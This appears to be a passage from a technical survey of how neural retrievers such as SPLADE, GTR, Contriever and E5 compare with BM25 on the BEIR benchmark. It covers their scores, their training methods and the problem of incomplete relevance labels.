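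Neither source tests the argument, and some BEIR scores fit it poorly. ANCE scored 0.654 on TREC-COVID, almost the same as BM25's 0.656, although that collection is full of new terms. DeepCT matches exact words, as BM25 does, but still scored lower than BM25 on BioASQ.

Dense models do learn to match words. *Are We There Yet?* (2022) measured how often a retriever's first result shared at most one word piece with the query. For most queries, BERT without retrieval training returned an irrelevant result with this little overlap. After training, TAS-B's first result shared no word piece with the query in 0.01 per cent of cases and only one in 2.64 per cent. But a passage that shares "prostate" and "cancer" with the query passes this check even if it never mentions the drug in the query.

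Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) ran a closer test in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*. They took 24 kinds of fact from Wikidata, a public database, and turned up to 1,000 facts of each kind into plain questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" They then searched Wikipedia with DPR and BM25. The scores are top-20 accuracy, and [E] stands for a name.

| Questions | BM25 | DPR, trained on Natural Questions | DPR, trained on four datasets |
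|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 64.4 | 80.1 | 79.4 |
| All 24 kinds of entity question | 72.0 | 49.7 | 56.7 |
| What is the capital of [E]? | 90.6 | 77.3 | 78.9 |
| Where was [E] born? | 75.3 | 25.4 | 41.8 |
| Who is [E]'s child? | 85.0 | 19.2 | 33.8 |

The documents came from Wikipedia, as in DPR's training, so a new kind of question was enough to reverse the result. The test suits BM25, though, because every question includes the exact name that is likely to appear in the right passage.

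Sciavolino and colleagues then asked whether the names or the questions caused the failure. They sorted entities by how many Wikipedia links point to them. DPR did well on the most linked entities but quickly got worse on rarer ones, while BM25's accuracy varied much less, which supports the rare-word explanation.

In their next experiment, they gave DPR further training on up to 8,000 facts of one kind, such as birthplaces, with no word piece from the training facts occurring in the test facts. Accuracy on birthplace questions rose from 25.4 to 73.9, just short of BM25's 75.3. On questions about who created something, it rose from 54.1 to 80.0 and passed BM25's 72.6. Training on a differently worded version of the question worked about as well. So DPR could handle new names once it had been trained on that kind of question.

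Most of the improvement came from retraining the passage encoder. Retraining it alone gave 72.8 on birthplaces, while retraining only the question encoder gave 45.4. Sciavolino and colleagues plotted the passage vectors and found that those answering birthplace questions were close together before the extra training and further apart afterwards. When the vectors are tightly clustered, the dot product barely differs between one person's passage and another's, however well the question encoder represents the name.

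The repair did not generalise. After training on birthplaces alone, DPR's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 80.1 to 62.8, and its average over all the entity questions reached only 56.2. Mixing in the original training data recovered part of the loss on Natural Questions but left the entity average at 47.4, slightly below its level before the repair. *Entity Retrieval for Answering Entity-Centric Questions* (Shavarani and Sarkar, 2024) avoided the problem by looking up documents for the entities named in a question instead of searching by similarity, and got more accurate answers.

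Rare words still affect which method does better in code search. In *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026), BM25 scored 1.00 and a dense retriever 0.33 on a bug report that names the function simplify_regexp. On a report with more common words, "Skipped DB cache deletion when culling offset is zero", BM25 scored 0.00 and the dense retriever 1.00. These two examples don't show the study's average results.

### Unfamiliar tasks and the choice of training data

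Thakur and colleagues also blame task shift, where a dataset requires a different kind of match from the one the model learned. Their main example is Touché, where the model must find good arguments on debate questions rather than answers to Bing queries. They did not test this separately. Unfamiliar tasks make results hard to predict, but they don't always favour BM25. On ArguAna, an even stranger task, TAS-B scored 0.429 and ANCE 0.415, against 0.315 for BM25, while ColBERT and the reranker scored below BM25. Kamalloo and colleagues later got 0.414 for BM25, which removes most of the dense models' lead.

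Ren, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *A Thorough Examination on Zero-shot Dense Retrieval*, ran the controlled experiments that BEIR lacked. They trained versions of one dense model, RocketQAv2, on different data and tested each on six BEIR datasets. BM25's average MRR@10 was 42.2 out of 100, compared with 38.5 for the version trained on MS MARCO and 33.2 for the version trained on Natural Questions.

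They then kept the MS MARCO passages and changed only the training queries. The average was 37.4 with MS MARCO's own queries and 29.2 with those from Natural Questions. The number of queries does not explain the gap, because a model trained on a tenth of MS MARCO's queries (about 50,000, similar to the number from Natural Questions) still averaged 37.2.

Ren and colleagues suggest that variety in the training queries matters. MS MARCO has many "what" and "how" questions and some yes-or-no questions, and about a quarter of its queries are not questions at all. SciFact's queries are all statements. They also found that models tended to do better on datasets whose queries shared more vocabulary with the training queries. They measured this overlap on the 10,000 most frequent words in each set, so the result supports the general idea of domain shift but is little evidence about names like AZD5153.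 Both patterns are suggestive at best, since they come from six target datasets and a handful of training sets.

### Short documents and the training loss

Thakur and colleagues found that TAS-B trailed ANCE by 17.3 points on TREC-COVID because it retrieved many papers that had a title but no abstract. About 42,000 of the 171,000 papers in the collection lack an abstract. The median document in TAS-B's top ten was 10 words long, compared with 160 for ANCE. On Touché, the medians were 14 words for TAS-B and 89 for ANCE.

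The two models differ in their base network, their loss and their negatives, so comparing them could not isolate the cause. Thakur and colleagues therefore trained two new models that were identical except for how they compare vectors. One used the dot product, the other the cosine:

$$q\cdot d=|q|\,|d|\cos\theta$$

The dot product depends on the angle $\theta$ between the vectors and on their lengths, while the cosine depends only on the angle. Longer texts tend to get longer vectors, so the dot product can favour them. If two document vectors make the same angle with the query but have lengths 12 and 10, their cosines are equal, and the dot product of the first is 20 per cent higher.

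The cosine model retrieved shorter documents than the dot-product model on every dataset Thakur and colleagues plotted. The dot-product model scored 15.3 points higher on TREC-COVID but lower on most other datasets. The similarity function is the only one of BEIR's proposed causes that they tested by changing one thing at a time. The experiment shows that the similarity function can create a length preference, but it doesn't prove that this caused TAS-B's preference.

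They also credit TAS-B's training loss for its lead over the other dense models, having beaten ANCE on 14 of the 18 datasets and DPR on 17. Standard contrastive training treats every unlabelled passage as wrong. TAS-B learned partly with a loss called Margin-MSE, which instead copies the judgement of a stronger model, the teacher:

$$L=\big[(s_{p^+}-s_{p^-})-(t_{p^+}-t_{p^-})\big]^2$$

Here $s$ is the score that the model being trained gives to the relevant passage $p^+$ or the negative $p^-$, and $t$ is the teacher's score. If the negative is actually a good answer, the teacher scores it nearly as high as $p^+$, and the loss doesn't push the two scores apart. This is a plausible reason for better transfer, but Thakur and colleagues call it speculation, and their comparison did not separate the effect of the loss from TAS-B's other differences.

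### Training on generated queries

BEIR included GenQ, an attempt to adapt a dense model to a new collection without labels. *Zero-shot Neural Passage Retrieval via Domain-targeted Synthetic Question Generation* (2020) had already tested the idea. Thakur and colleagues trained T5, a text-generating network, to write queries from MS MARCO passages. For each BEIR dataset, they used T5 to generate five queries per document for up to 100,000 documents, then trained a separate copy of TAS-B further on the resulting pairs.

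GenQ scored higher than TAS-B on eight datasets, lower on nine and the same on one. Its largest gain was on TREC-COVID, from TAS-B's 0.481 to 0.619. It also gained on ArguAna (0.429 to 0.493), the CQADupStack forum questions (0.314 to 0.347) and, by less than 0.01, the finance questions in FiQA. The largest losses were on general collections, with scores falling from 0.463 to 0.358 on Natural Questions, from 0.427 to 0.362 on Robust04 and from 0.384 to 0.328 on DBPedia.

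One possible reason is low coverage, since 100,000 documents are less than 4 per cent of any Wikipedia collection. However, they are under 1 per cent of BioASQ, where GenQ still gained 1.5 points. Another possible reason is that the extra training dropped the teacher and again treated other passages in the batch as wrong. A later method, GPL, kept the generated queries and used a cross-encoder to score each query-passage pair. According to Thakur's talk, GPL averaged 51.5 on six BEIR datasets, against 45.2 for TAS-B.

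### What 18 datasets can show about "any domain"

BEIR's clearest result is that a large win on MS MARCO or Natural Questions does not show that a model is a better search engine in general. DPR, ANCE and SPARTA are counterexamples, and one would have been enough. A claim about how often neural retrievers lose to BM25 needs more evidence, because the rate depends on which datasets are chosen.

Thakur and colleagues chose existing, well-known datasets that they judged diverse and difficult. That is a reasonable way to build a benchmark, but the datasets are not a random sample of what people search. Five of the 18 use Wikipedia text, and two of those, FEVER and Climate-FEVER, use nearly the same 5.4 million entries. Five more contain biomedical or other scientific papers. None contains court rulings, company emails or program files. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark has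 no languages other than English, few long documents, and no signals such as clicks, dates or links, which real search engines use alongside the text.

TAS-B beat BM25 on 8 of 18 datasets, which is too few datasets and too narrow a gap to show which is better. If each dataset were a coin toss, a system would win eight or fewer about 41 per cent of the time. A record as poor as ANCE's four wins would occur less than 2 per cent of the time, and one as good as the reranker's 16 less than 0.1 per cent. These odds assume the datasets are independent, but many share Wikipedia text, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the odds suggest. BM25's standing also came partly from the labels, since the TREC-COVID judges had seen far more of its top results than of the dense models'.

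BEIR also tested only a sample of retrieval systems. All the dense retrievers were built on BERT or close relatives, and most were trained on a single dataset. Ren and colleagues' RocketQAv2, trained on MS MARCO, scored 50.8 on Natural Questions against 31.3 for BM25. It also beat BM25 on FiQA and SCIDOCS but scored far below it on SciFact and BioASQ. The reranker's strong average is partly due to BM25, which chose the 100 documents that the reranker reordered, so BEIR can't show how a cross-encoder would do on an unfamiliar domain without that help.

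## 2021 to 2023: The first neural retrievers to score above BM25 on BEIR

Neural retrievers soon beat BM25 on BEIR, but the date depends on what counts as beating it. In the original results of April 2021, ColBERT's average was already slightly above BM25's, though it won on only nine of the 18 datasets. SPLADE v2, published that September, clearly led on average and won on most of the datasets its developers tested. In December 2022, Microsoft researchers presented E5 as the first model to beat BM25 on BEIR without any labelled training data. None of the five leading systems that Kamalloo and colleagues reran met the stricter standard of never doing much worse than BM25 on any dataset.

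### SPLADE v2

SPLADE gives a document weights on vocabulary entries, including words the document does not contain. The first version, from earlier in 2021, summed BERT's outputs for each entry over all positions in the text, so an entry that fit many positions weakly could get more weight than one that fit a single position very well. *SPLADE v2* (Formal, Piwowarski and colleagues, 2021) replaced the sum with the maximum, as in the formula for $v_t$ given earlier.

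They kept the sparsity penalty from the first version. For a batch of $N$ documents it is

$$\ell=\sum_{t}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}v_t^{(d_i)}\right)^2$$

where $v_t^{(d_i)}$ is the weight of entry $t$ in document $i$. The penalty takes each entry's average weight over the batch, squares it and adds up the results. Two entries with an average weight of 0.1 each cost 0.02 together, while one entry with an average of 0.2 costs 0.04. Training therefore discourages the network from putting weight on the same few entries in every document, which would give those entries very long lists in the index. Queries have their own penalty, which can be stronger because short queries make search faster.

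The other change was distillation in two rounds. Formal and colleagues first trained a SPLADE model and a reranker on MS MARCO. They then used that SPLADE model to find harder negatives, scored them with the reranker, and trained a new SPLADE model from scratch to copy the reranker's score differences. They used the Margin-MSE loss, as in TAS-B.

They tested the versions on MS MARCO and on the 13 BEIR datasets that were readily available.

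| System | MS MARCO, MRR@10 | BEIR average (13 datasets), nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.184 | 0.456 |
| SPLADE with the sum | 0.322 | 0.451 |
| SPLADE with the maximum | 0.340 | 0.464 |
| SPLADE with the maximum and distillation | 0.368 | 0.506 |

The distilled model beat BM25 on 11 of the 13 datasets, tied on SCIDOCS and lost only on Touché-2020, where it scored 0.364 against BM25's 0.614 on an older release of the data. Without Touché, BM25 averages 0.443 and the first SPLADE 0.464, so the first SPLADE's average fell below BM25's only because of this one dataset, which has 49 queries.

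A separate team got a result similar to the distilled model's with its own SPLADE, trained on MS MARCO. *Approximate Cluster-Based Sparse Document Retrieval with Segmented Maximum Term Weights* (2024) reports that this model averaged 0.501 on the same 13 datasets. The published average for SPLADE++, the 2022 successor to SPLADE v2, is 0.507.

### ColBERTv2 and GTR

Three more models passed BM25's average in December 2021. *ColBERTv2* kept ColBERT's scoring rule, which matches each query token to its most similar document token, but compressed the index. The original stored 128 numbers per token, or 256 bytes at 16 bits per number. ColBERTv2 stores the label of the nearest of a fixed set of reference vectors, plus the difference from it, rounded to one or two bits per number. This takes 20 or 36 bytes per token and makes the whole index 6 to 10 times smaller. In training, a reranker scored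 the candidate passages, which reduces the harm from good answers that were never labelled. On the 13 datasets used for SPLADE v2, ColBERTv2's published scores average 0.499, compared with 0.440 for BM25 in the original BEIR table. ColBERTv2 scored below BM25 on Touché, Climate-FEVER and SCIDOCS.

GTR, from Google, was a test of a common explanation for the failures of dense retrievers. Thakur and colleagues, among others, had suggested that a single dot product between two vectors allows too little interaction between query and document. Ni, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Dual Encoders Are Generalizable Retrievers*, kept the dot product and the 768-number vector, and enlarged only the network that produces the vector. They trained it first on two billion question-answer pairs from websites such as Reddit and Stack Overflow, then on MS MARCO. These are the averages on all 18 BEIR datasets,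 where BM25 scored 0.423:

| GTR model | Parameters | MS MARCO training only | Web pairs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 110 million | 0.387 | 0.295 | 0.416 |
| Large | 335 million | 0.412 | 0.315 | 0.445 |
| XL | 1.24 billion | 0.433 | 0.315 | 0.453 |
| XXL | 4.8 billion | 0.430 | 0.332 | 0.458 |

The smallest model still averaged below BM25, but the three larger ones averaged above it, so the dot product was not the reason dense models had trailed BM25. Labelled data mattered a great deal, since no model trained only on web pairs came near BM25, but a small amount was enough. The XXL model averaged 0.465 when trained on a random tenth of the MS MARCO queries, slightly more than with all of them. Ren and colleagues had also found that cutting MS MARCO's queries to a tenth barely hurt their model. The source of the labels mattered more than the number, and the XL model scored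 0.407 when trained on Natural Questions instead of MS MARCO.

GTR's XXL model beat BM25 on 10 of the 18 datasets and trailed by 0.013 or less on three more. It was well behind on the other five: TREC-COVID (0.501 against BM25's 0.656), BioASQ (0.324 against 0.465), Touché (0.256 against 0.367), Signal-1M (0.273 against 0.330) and TREC-NEWS (0.346 against 0.398). The XXL model is 44 times the size of the smallest GTR model and scored 0.053 higher on BioASQ, which closed about a quarter of the gap to BM25. On FiQA, where the smallest model already beat BM25, the XXL model scored 0.118 higher.

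### Beating BM25 without labelled data

BM25 needs no labelled queries, so some researchers argued that the fair comparison was with neural models trained without any. Izacard, Caron and colleagues (2021) built Contriever at Meta for this purpose and described it in *Towards Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning*. Contrastive training needs pairs of texts that belong together, and Contriever gets them from unlabelled documents. The procedure takes a 256-token passage from Wikipedia or a web crawl and cuts out two random spans, each 5 to 50 per cent of the passage's length. It deletes a tenth of the tokens at random, then trains the network to give the two spans similar vectors and spans from other documents different ones.

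The spans often overlap, which trains the network to give weight to exact matches, much as BM25 does. An older method, the inverse cloze task, uses a span as the query and the rest of the passage as the document, so the two share less text. In a smaller test, random spans averaged 0.322 on BEIR and the inverse cloze task 0.259. The largest gain was on Quora's duplicate questions, from 0.276 with the inverse cloze task to 0.754 with random spans.

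Contriever also needs many negatives. It compares every new query with a queue of 131,072 vectors from earlier batches. These vectors would soon be out of date if the network that made them changed quickly, so a second copy of the network produces them. After each training step, this copy moves only 0.05 per cent of the way towards the main network.

Izacard and colleagues first wrote in their abstract that Contriever outperformed BM25 on 11 of 15 BEIR datasets, without naming the measure. The abstract of the final version, *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning*, specified Recall@100. By nDCG@10, BEIR's main measure, Contriever beat BM25 on 3 of the 15 datasets and averaged 0.360 against 0.417. Its average Recall@100 was also lower, at 60.1 per cent against 63.6, because it won narrowly on many datasets but lost badly on TREC-COVID (17.2 against 49.8) and Touché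 (22.5 against 53.8). Izacard and colleagues point out that Contriever's training text dates from before the pandemic. They prefer recall because a reranker or a language model often processes the results afterwards. That is a fair reason, but outperforming BM25 on recall is different from outperforming it on nDCG@10. The 15 datasets also include MS MARCO, which BEIR averages usually leave out.

After further training on labelled data from MS MARCO, Contriever averaged 0.466 on 14 datasets, against 0.430 for BM25, and scored higher on 12 of them. Plain BERT with the same MS MARCO training did clearly worse, so Contriever's earlier training on unlabelled text helped. A few labels from the target collection helped even more. With 729 labelled SciFact queries, Contriever scored 0.840 on SciFact, against 0.665 for BM25, although that is an in-domain result.

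OpenAI's cpt-text, released in January 2022, applied a similar idea at a much larger scale, with up to 175 billion parameters. Its training pairs were neighbouring pieces of text from the internet. OpenAI reported scores on 11 BEIR datasets, where the models that led BM25 had been trained further on labelled data from MS MARCO.

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *LaPraDoR*, trained a dense retriever without supervised data and then added lexical matching to its scores, so the full system is a hybrid. The two spans in a training pair, taken at random from one document, can be about different things, so *Unsupervised Dense Retrieval with Relevance-Aware Contrastive Pre-Training* used the partly trained model to estimate how related they are and gave unrelated pairs less weight. The resulting model improved on Contriever throughout, but needed further pretraining to beat BM25.

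E5 scored above BM25 on BEIR by training on better text pairs. Microsoft's researchers collected 1.3 billion existing pairs from the web and other text collections, including Reddit posts with their comments, Stack Exchange questions with upvoted answers, and scientific paper titles with their abstracts. They trained a first model on all the pairs, then used it to rank the second text of each pair against a million random passages. They kept a pair only if that text ranked in the top two, which left about 270 million pairs.

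Trained on these pairs alone, the large E5 model averaged 0.442 on the same 15 datasets used for Contriever, and the base model averaged 0.429. Both beat BM25, which averaged 0.417, but the small model scored 0.408. The large model beat BM25 on ten datasets and lost on TREC-COVID, Touché, HotpotQA, FEVER and Climate-FEVER. The claim therefore holds for average scores, and only for two of the three model sizes. "Without labelled data" is true only in the narrow sense that no annotator judged relevance for E5. Upvotes on answers are a kind of human judgement, and people wrote the questions, whereas Contriever was trained without upvotes or human-written questions.

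### One rerun on all 18 datasets

These are the developers' own results, with each model's wins over BM25 counted from the published scores.

| Model | Date | Datasets | Average nDCG@10 | BM25 on the same datasets | Wins over BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPLADE v2, distilled | September 2021 | 13 | 0.506 | 0.456 | 11 |
| ColBERTv2 | December 2021 | 13 | 0.499 | 0.440 | 10 |
| GTR-XXL | December 2021 | 18 | 0.458 | 0.423 | 10 |
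| Contriever, no labels | December 2021 | 15 | 0.360 | 0.417 | 3 |
| Contriever, MS MARCO | December 2021 | 14 | 0.466 | 0.430 | 12 |
| E5-large, no labels | December 2022 | 15 | 0.442 | 0.417 | 10 |

BM25's average on BEIR ranges from 0.417 to 0.456, depending on the choice of datasets and data releases. GTR's average of 0.458 is lower than ColBERTv2's 0.499, but GTR's average includes BioASQ and Signal-1M, on which dense models do badly, while ColBERTv2's average leaves them out.

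In a 2023 preprint, Kamalloo and colleagues complained that researchers copied scores from one another's papers. This can mislead, as in the Contriever paper, whose results table lists SPLADE v2 at 0.364 on Touché and BM25 at 0.367. The two look about equal, but Formal and colleagues got the 0.364 on the older Touché release, where BM25 scored 0.614.

Kamalloo and colleagues used public code to rerun five systems on all 18 datasets. Their Contriever is the version trained on MS MARCO, and their SPLADE is a SPLADE++ model. They also tested a hybrid, which takes the top 1,000 results from SPLADE and from Contriever, rescales each system's scores to run from 0 to 1, and averages them.

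| System | Type | Average nDCG@10 | Wins over BM25 | Largest loss to BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | lexical | 0.429 | | |
| uniCOIL, no expansion | learned sparse | 0.428 | 9 | 0.127 (Quora) |
| TAS-B | dense | 0.424 | 8 | 0.151 (TREC-COVID) |
| Contriever | dense | 0.448 | 14 | 0.163 (Touché) |
| SPLADE | learned sparse | 0.477 | 16 | 0.120 (Touché) |
| SPLADE and Contriever | hybrid | 0.485 | 15 | 0.134 (Touché) |

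Contriever's lead over BM25 fell from 0.036 in its own paper to 0.019 here, partly because the 18 datasets include BioASQ and Signal-1M, which were not among the 14 in that paper. SPLADE's lead of 0.048 is close to the 0.050 that Formal and colleagues reported for its predecessor. The hybrid has the highest average but beats BM25 on one fewer dataset than SPLADE does. Kamalloo and colleagues write that the hybrid loses to BM25 on two datasets, Signal-1M and Touché, but in their scores it also loses slightly on BioASQ (0.457 to 0.465).

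SPLADE's wins over BM25 rose from 15 in the 2023 preprint to 16 in the final paper, which used a different trained copy of the model. The preprint's copy averaged 0.474 and scored 0.394 on TREC-NEWS, just below BM25's 0.398. The final paper's copy scored 0.415 there, which added the extra win.

TAS-B's score depends on how researchers encode long documents. Most encode only the beginning of each document because the networks have a length limit. Kamalloo and colleagues also tried splitting documents into overlapping windows of eight sentences and scoring each document by its best window. This raised TAS-B's score from 0.414 to 0.424, the figure in the table.

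### Why learned sparse models transferred better

SPLADE's lead over Contriever is widest on the biomedical datasets, with 0.498 against 0.383 on BioASQ and 0.727 against 0.596 on TREC-COVID. Kamalloo and colleagues attribute this to specialised terms such as AZD5153, which a sparse model can match by putting weight directly on the pieces of the name. uniCOIL's results support this explanation. It learns weights only for the words in a text, and its average is no better than BM25's, but it scored 0.477 on BioASQ and 0.640 on TREC-COVID, well above both dense models.

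Exact matching is only part of the explanation, because uniCOIL also uses it and scored lower than SPLADE. The main difference between the two is expansion, the weight SPLADE puts on words that are not in the text. *SPRINT* (2023), a study of learned sparse models on BEIR, found that most of SPLADE v2's nonzero weights were on vocabulary entries that did not occur in the passage. Without these weights, the model scored lower than uniCOIL on six of eight datasets. In the same study, adding docT5query's machine-written questions to the documents raised uniCOIL's average by 1.3 points out of 100, and that of TILDEv2, a similar model, by 3.1.

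SPLADE's vocabulary did not help it. BERT's word pieces are a handicap for word matching, as Kamalloo and colleagues showed by running BM25 on them. With title and text in a single index field, BM25 averaged 0.424 on whole words and 0.404 on word pieces. On BioASQ it fell from 0.522 to 0.419, because splitting a long technical word produces short fragments that also occur in unrelated words. (The score of 0.522 is also higher than SPLADE's 0.498, so SPLADE's win on BioASQ depends on how BM25 indexes titles.)

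Training methods also account for some of the gap. In Formal and colleagues' tests, distillation added 0.042 to SPLADE's average, most of its 0.050 lead over BM25. Contriever had no distillation and a simpler choice of negatives. Even without distillation, SPLADE scored 0.464 on the 13 datasets, against 0.437 for TAS-B with distillation, so the sparse design probably has some advantage of its own. But the two models also differed in training loss and batch construction, so the size of that advantage is unclear from this comparison.

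The rare-word explanation doesn't fit the results for the tweets in Signal-1M, though Kamalloo and colleagues apply it there too. SPLADE (0.301) and uniCOIL (0.275) can both match rare words exactly, but they scored below BM25 (0.330). Word pieces don't explain the gap either, since BM25 scored higher with them (0.350).

### Macro-averages and effect sizes

Kamalloo and colleagues call the macro-average "inherently flawed" for three reasons. A score of 0.4 on one dataset does not mean the same as 0.4 on another. One extreme result can change the average a lot, as the Touché result did for the first SPLADE. And a plain average doesn't account for how hard each dataset is, or how large a difference in scores is relative to the noise.

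They propose a meta-analysis, the method medical researchers use to combine several trials of one treatment. For each dataset $i$, it takes the mean difference $\delta_i$ between two systems' nDCG@10 over the queries, together with its standard error $s_i$. It then combines them as

$$\hat{\mu}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{s_i^2+\tau^2}$$

This is a random-effects model, which assumes that the true difference varies across datasets with variance $\tau^2$. A dataset with few queries has a large $s_i$ and so gets less weight. If $\tau^2$ is large compared with the standard errors, all the datasets get similar weights.

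The hybrid's overall advantage, estimated with this method, was 0.02 over Contriever (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.03) and 0.01 over SPLADE (0.01 to 0.02). Both advantages are statistically significant, but the hybrid was significantly better than Contriever on only 16 of the 29 individual datasets and than SPLADE on 14.

The analysis has 29 cases because it counts the 12 forums in CQADupStack as separate datasets. In the comparison with Contriever, these forums carry about 43 per cent of the total weight, compared with one eighteenth in the macro-average. The method corrects for noisy datasets, but its results still depend on how researchers divide up the benchmark. Kamalloo and colleagues did not use it to compare retrievers with BM25, so it can't show whether SPLADE's or Contriever's lead over BM25 is significant across domains.

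To decide whether a neural model could replace BM25, Kamalloo and colleagues used a simpler standard, that a deployed model should do no worse than BM25 on any kind of data. All four neural models did substantially worse on at least one dataset, so they concluded that none was "viable as a replacement yet". They then tested the hybrid and found it more robust than any single model, but it still scored 0.134 below BM25 on Touché.

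The standard suits a company that already runs BM25 and wants to avoid making any of its searches worse. It is demanding for the newer models, because BM25 would fail the same test in reverse, scoring 0.209 lower than SPLADE on Natural Questions and 0.124 lower on DBPedia. SPLADE fails almost entirely because of Touché. Its only other loss to BM25 was 0.029, on Signal-1M.

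## 2021 to 2024: Checking BEIR's relevance labels and BM25 settings

SPLADE and Contriever lost to BM25 by their widest margins on Touché-2020, where assessors judged only about 45 of the 382,545 documents for each query. A neural model could score badly because it retrieved irrelevant documents or because it retrieved relevant ones that nobody had judged. From 2021 on, several groups judged previously unjudged documents to find out which explanation was right. Others showed that BM25's published scores were also less reliable than they appeared.

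Holes in the relevance labels favour systems similar to those whose results the assessors saw. If those systems matched words, the known relevant documents mostly share words with the query, and a new word-matching system will return many of them. A dense retriever's good results are more likely to be unjudged. BEIR inherited labels of this kind. According to Thakur and colleagues, BioASQ's organisers used word matching to find candidate papers, and seven of the eight techniques used to find candidate tweets for Signal-1M also relied on it.

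### Judging the holes in TREC-COVID

Thakur and colleagues measured the effect on TREC-COVID. They counted the holes, or unjudged documents, in each system's top ten and then judged them, 980 query-document pairs in all. They followed the original guidelines and did not know which system had returned which document.

| System | Holes in the top ten | nDCG@10, original labels | nDCG@10, holes judged |
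|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 6.4% | 0.656 | 0.668 |
| docT5query | 2.8% | 0.713 | 0.714 |
| DeepCT | 19.4% | 0.406 | 0.472 |
| SPARTA | 12.4% | 0.538 | 0.624 |
| DPR | 30.6% | 0.332 | 0.445 |
| ANCE | 14.4% | 0.654 | 0.735 |
| TAS-B | 31.8% | 0.481 | 0.555 |
| ColBERT | 12.4% | 0.677 | 0.735 |
| BM25, then a cross-encoder | 1.6% | 0.757 | 0.760 |

ANCE had been level with BM25 and was now 0.067 ahead. The reranker's score barely changed, since all its documents came from BM25's list and assessors had already judged nearly all of them.

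More holes did not always mean a larger gain. TAS-B had more than twice ANCE's share of holes but gained slightly less, and it stayed 0.113 behind BM25. This fits the fact that TAS-B tended to return papers with a title but no abstract, many of which were probably irrelevant, as the scoring had assumed. DeepCT matches exact words, yet a fifth of its results were holes, so the pool did not simply favour word matching over meaning.

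The correction has a large effect on TREC-COVID but little effect on the benchmark as a whole. ANCE's average over the 18 datasets was 0.035 below BM25's, and the new labels narrow that gap by 0.004.

### A 1999 collection that held up

Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, ran a similar check on TREC-8, a collection of about 525,000 newspaper articles and government documents. In 1999, assessors had judged the top 100 results of 71 runs for each of its 50 topics, 86,830 documents in total. Voorhees and colleagues added five new runs: BM25, BM25 with query expansion, a BERT reranker, the dense retriever TCT-ColBERT, and uniCOIL. They pooled the top 50 results from these runs and from 52 old runs that had not contributed to the original pool, and TREC assessors judged the 3,842 documents that had no label.

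Only 158 of the newly judged documents, about 4 per cent, were relevant. The researchers then ranked all 134 runs with the old labels and with the expanded ones, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.993 for average precision and 0.999 for precision in the first ten results. TCT-ColBERT stayed in 96th place, and BM25 moved from 76th to 74th.

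Thirteen of the original runs were manual, with people rewriting queries or working through results by hand. Of the 4,728 known relevant documents, 1,131 were found only by these runs. Voorhees and colleagues removed those 1,131 and tried to recover them with the neural runs and the unused automatic ones. They recovered fewer than 100. TCT-ColBERT, a dense model, found 50 of these, and BM25 with expansion found only two.

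The neural models that Voorhees and colleagues tested had trained only on MS MARCO, and the dense and sparse ones scored below BM25, so a stronger model might have found more relevant documents missing from the labels. They think this is unlikely to change the result, because such a model would have to rank many of these missing documents above most of the known relevant ones. They limit the claim to TREC-8 and collections built like it. BEIR's Robust04 uses the same documents with additional topics, so its labels are probably among the fairest in the benchmark.

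The number of relevant documents per query is a likelier reason than pool depth alone for why TREC-8's judgements held up and TREC-COVID's didn't. TREC-COVID has about 1,330 judgements per query, close to Robust04's 1,250, but it has about 490 relevant documents per query, compared with 95 in TREC-8. TREC assessors tried out searches before fixing a topic and chose topics with limited numbers of relevant documents. When a topic has hundreds, a new system can fill its top ten with relevant papers that no one has judged.

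### One label per query

MS MARCO's labels are much sparser. Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues note in *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (2021) that 94 per cent of its 6,980 development queries have a single labelled passage. Annotators picked that passage from Bing's results, apparently without being told to find the best answer. RocketQA's developers had already checked some of their retriever's unlabelled top results by hand and judged 70 per cent of those relevant.

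Arabzadeh and colleagues compared the official labels with the top results of a BERT reranking system. The two agreed on 1,868 queries. On the other 5,112, crowd workers saw both passages side by side and preferred the system's in 58.6 per cent of cases. The workers were not very reliable, since they preferred the labelled passage to the system's second choice only 65.7 per cent of the time when the system had ranked the labelled passage first. Even so, Arabzadeh and colleagues call the system "better than perfect" because workers preferred its top results more often than the official answers, which a perfect ranker would always return.

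They then took 500 queries, had workers compare the top passages of leading leaderboard runs in pairs, and made the winning passage for each query its new label. Under these labels, a ranking that always put the official passage first would have an MRR@10 of 0.332, while the best real run scored 0.583. Of the runs they had obtained, the one with the best official score fell behind several others. Differences near the top of the MS MARCO leaderboard were therefore a poor guide to which system people would prefer. The workers did not compare BM25's top passages, so the experiment does not show whether better labels would help BM25 too.

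A later relabelling did include BM25. Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Completing Missing Annotation*, took 3,657 queries from MS MARCO, Natural Questions and five subject areas of RobustQA, another question-answering benchmark. They collected the top ten results of 25 systems. Two copies of the language model Llama 3.3 then argued over each passage, one starting from the position that it was relevant and the other that it was not. If they agreed within two rounds, their answer became the label. Otherwise, people decided. On 700 test pairs, the labels the two copies agreed on had a balanced accuracy of 95.2 per cent against expert judgements. The method found 29,824 relevant passages that had no label, compared with 6,976 that did.

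These figures are Hit@10 scores, the share of queries with at least one relevant passage in the first ten results. Arctic is a dense model from 2024.

| System | Original labels | With the added labels |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Contriever | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| ANCE | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| SPLADE | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Arctic | 0.76 | 0.87 |

Adding the missing labels raised BM25's Hit@10 more than that of any other system that ran without a reranker or query rewriting, although BM25 had returned fewer unlabelled relevant passages than most of the strong models (14.6 per cent of its top ten, against 20.8 for Arctic). Hit@10 counts a query as a success if the top ten contains at least one labelled relevant passage, so extra labels help only on queries where a system had none, and BM25 had many more of those than Arctic. The sparse labels had understated BM25's performance on these datasets,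 though it still trailed SPLADE by 0.15, down from 0.27.

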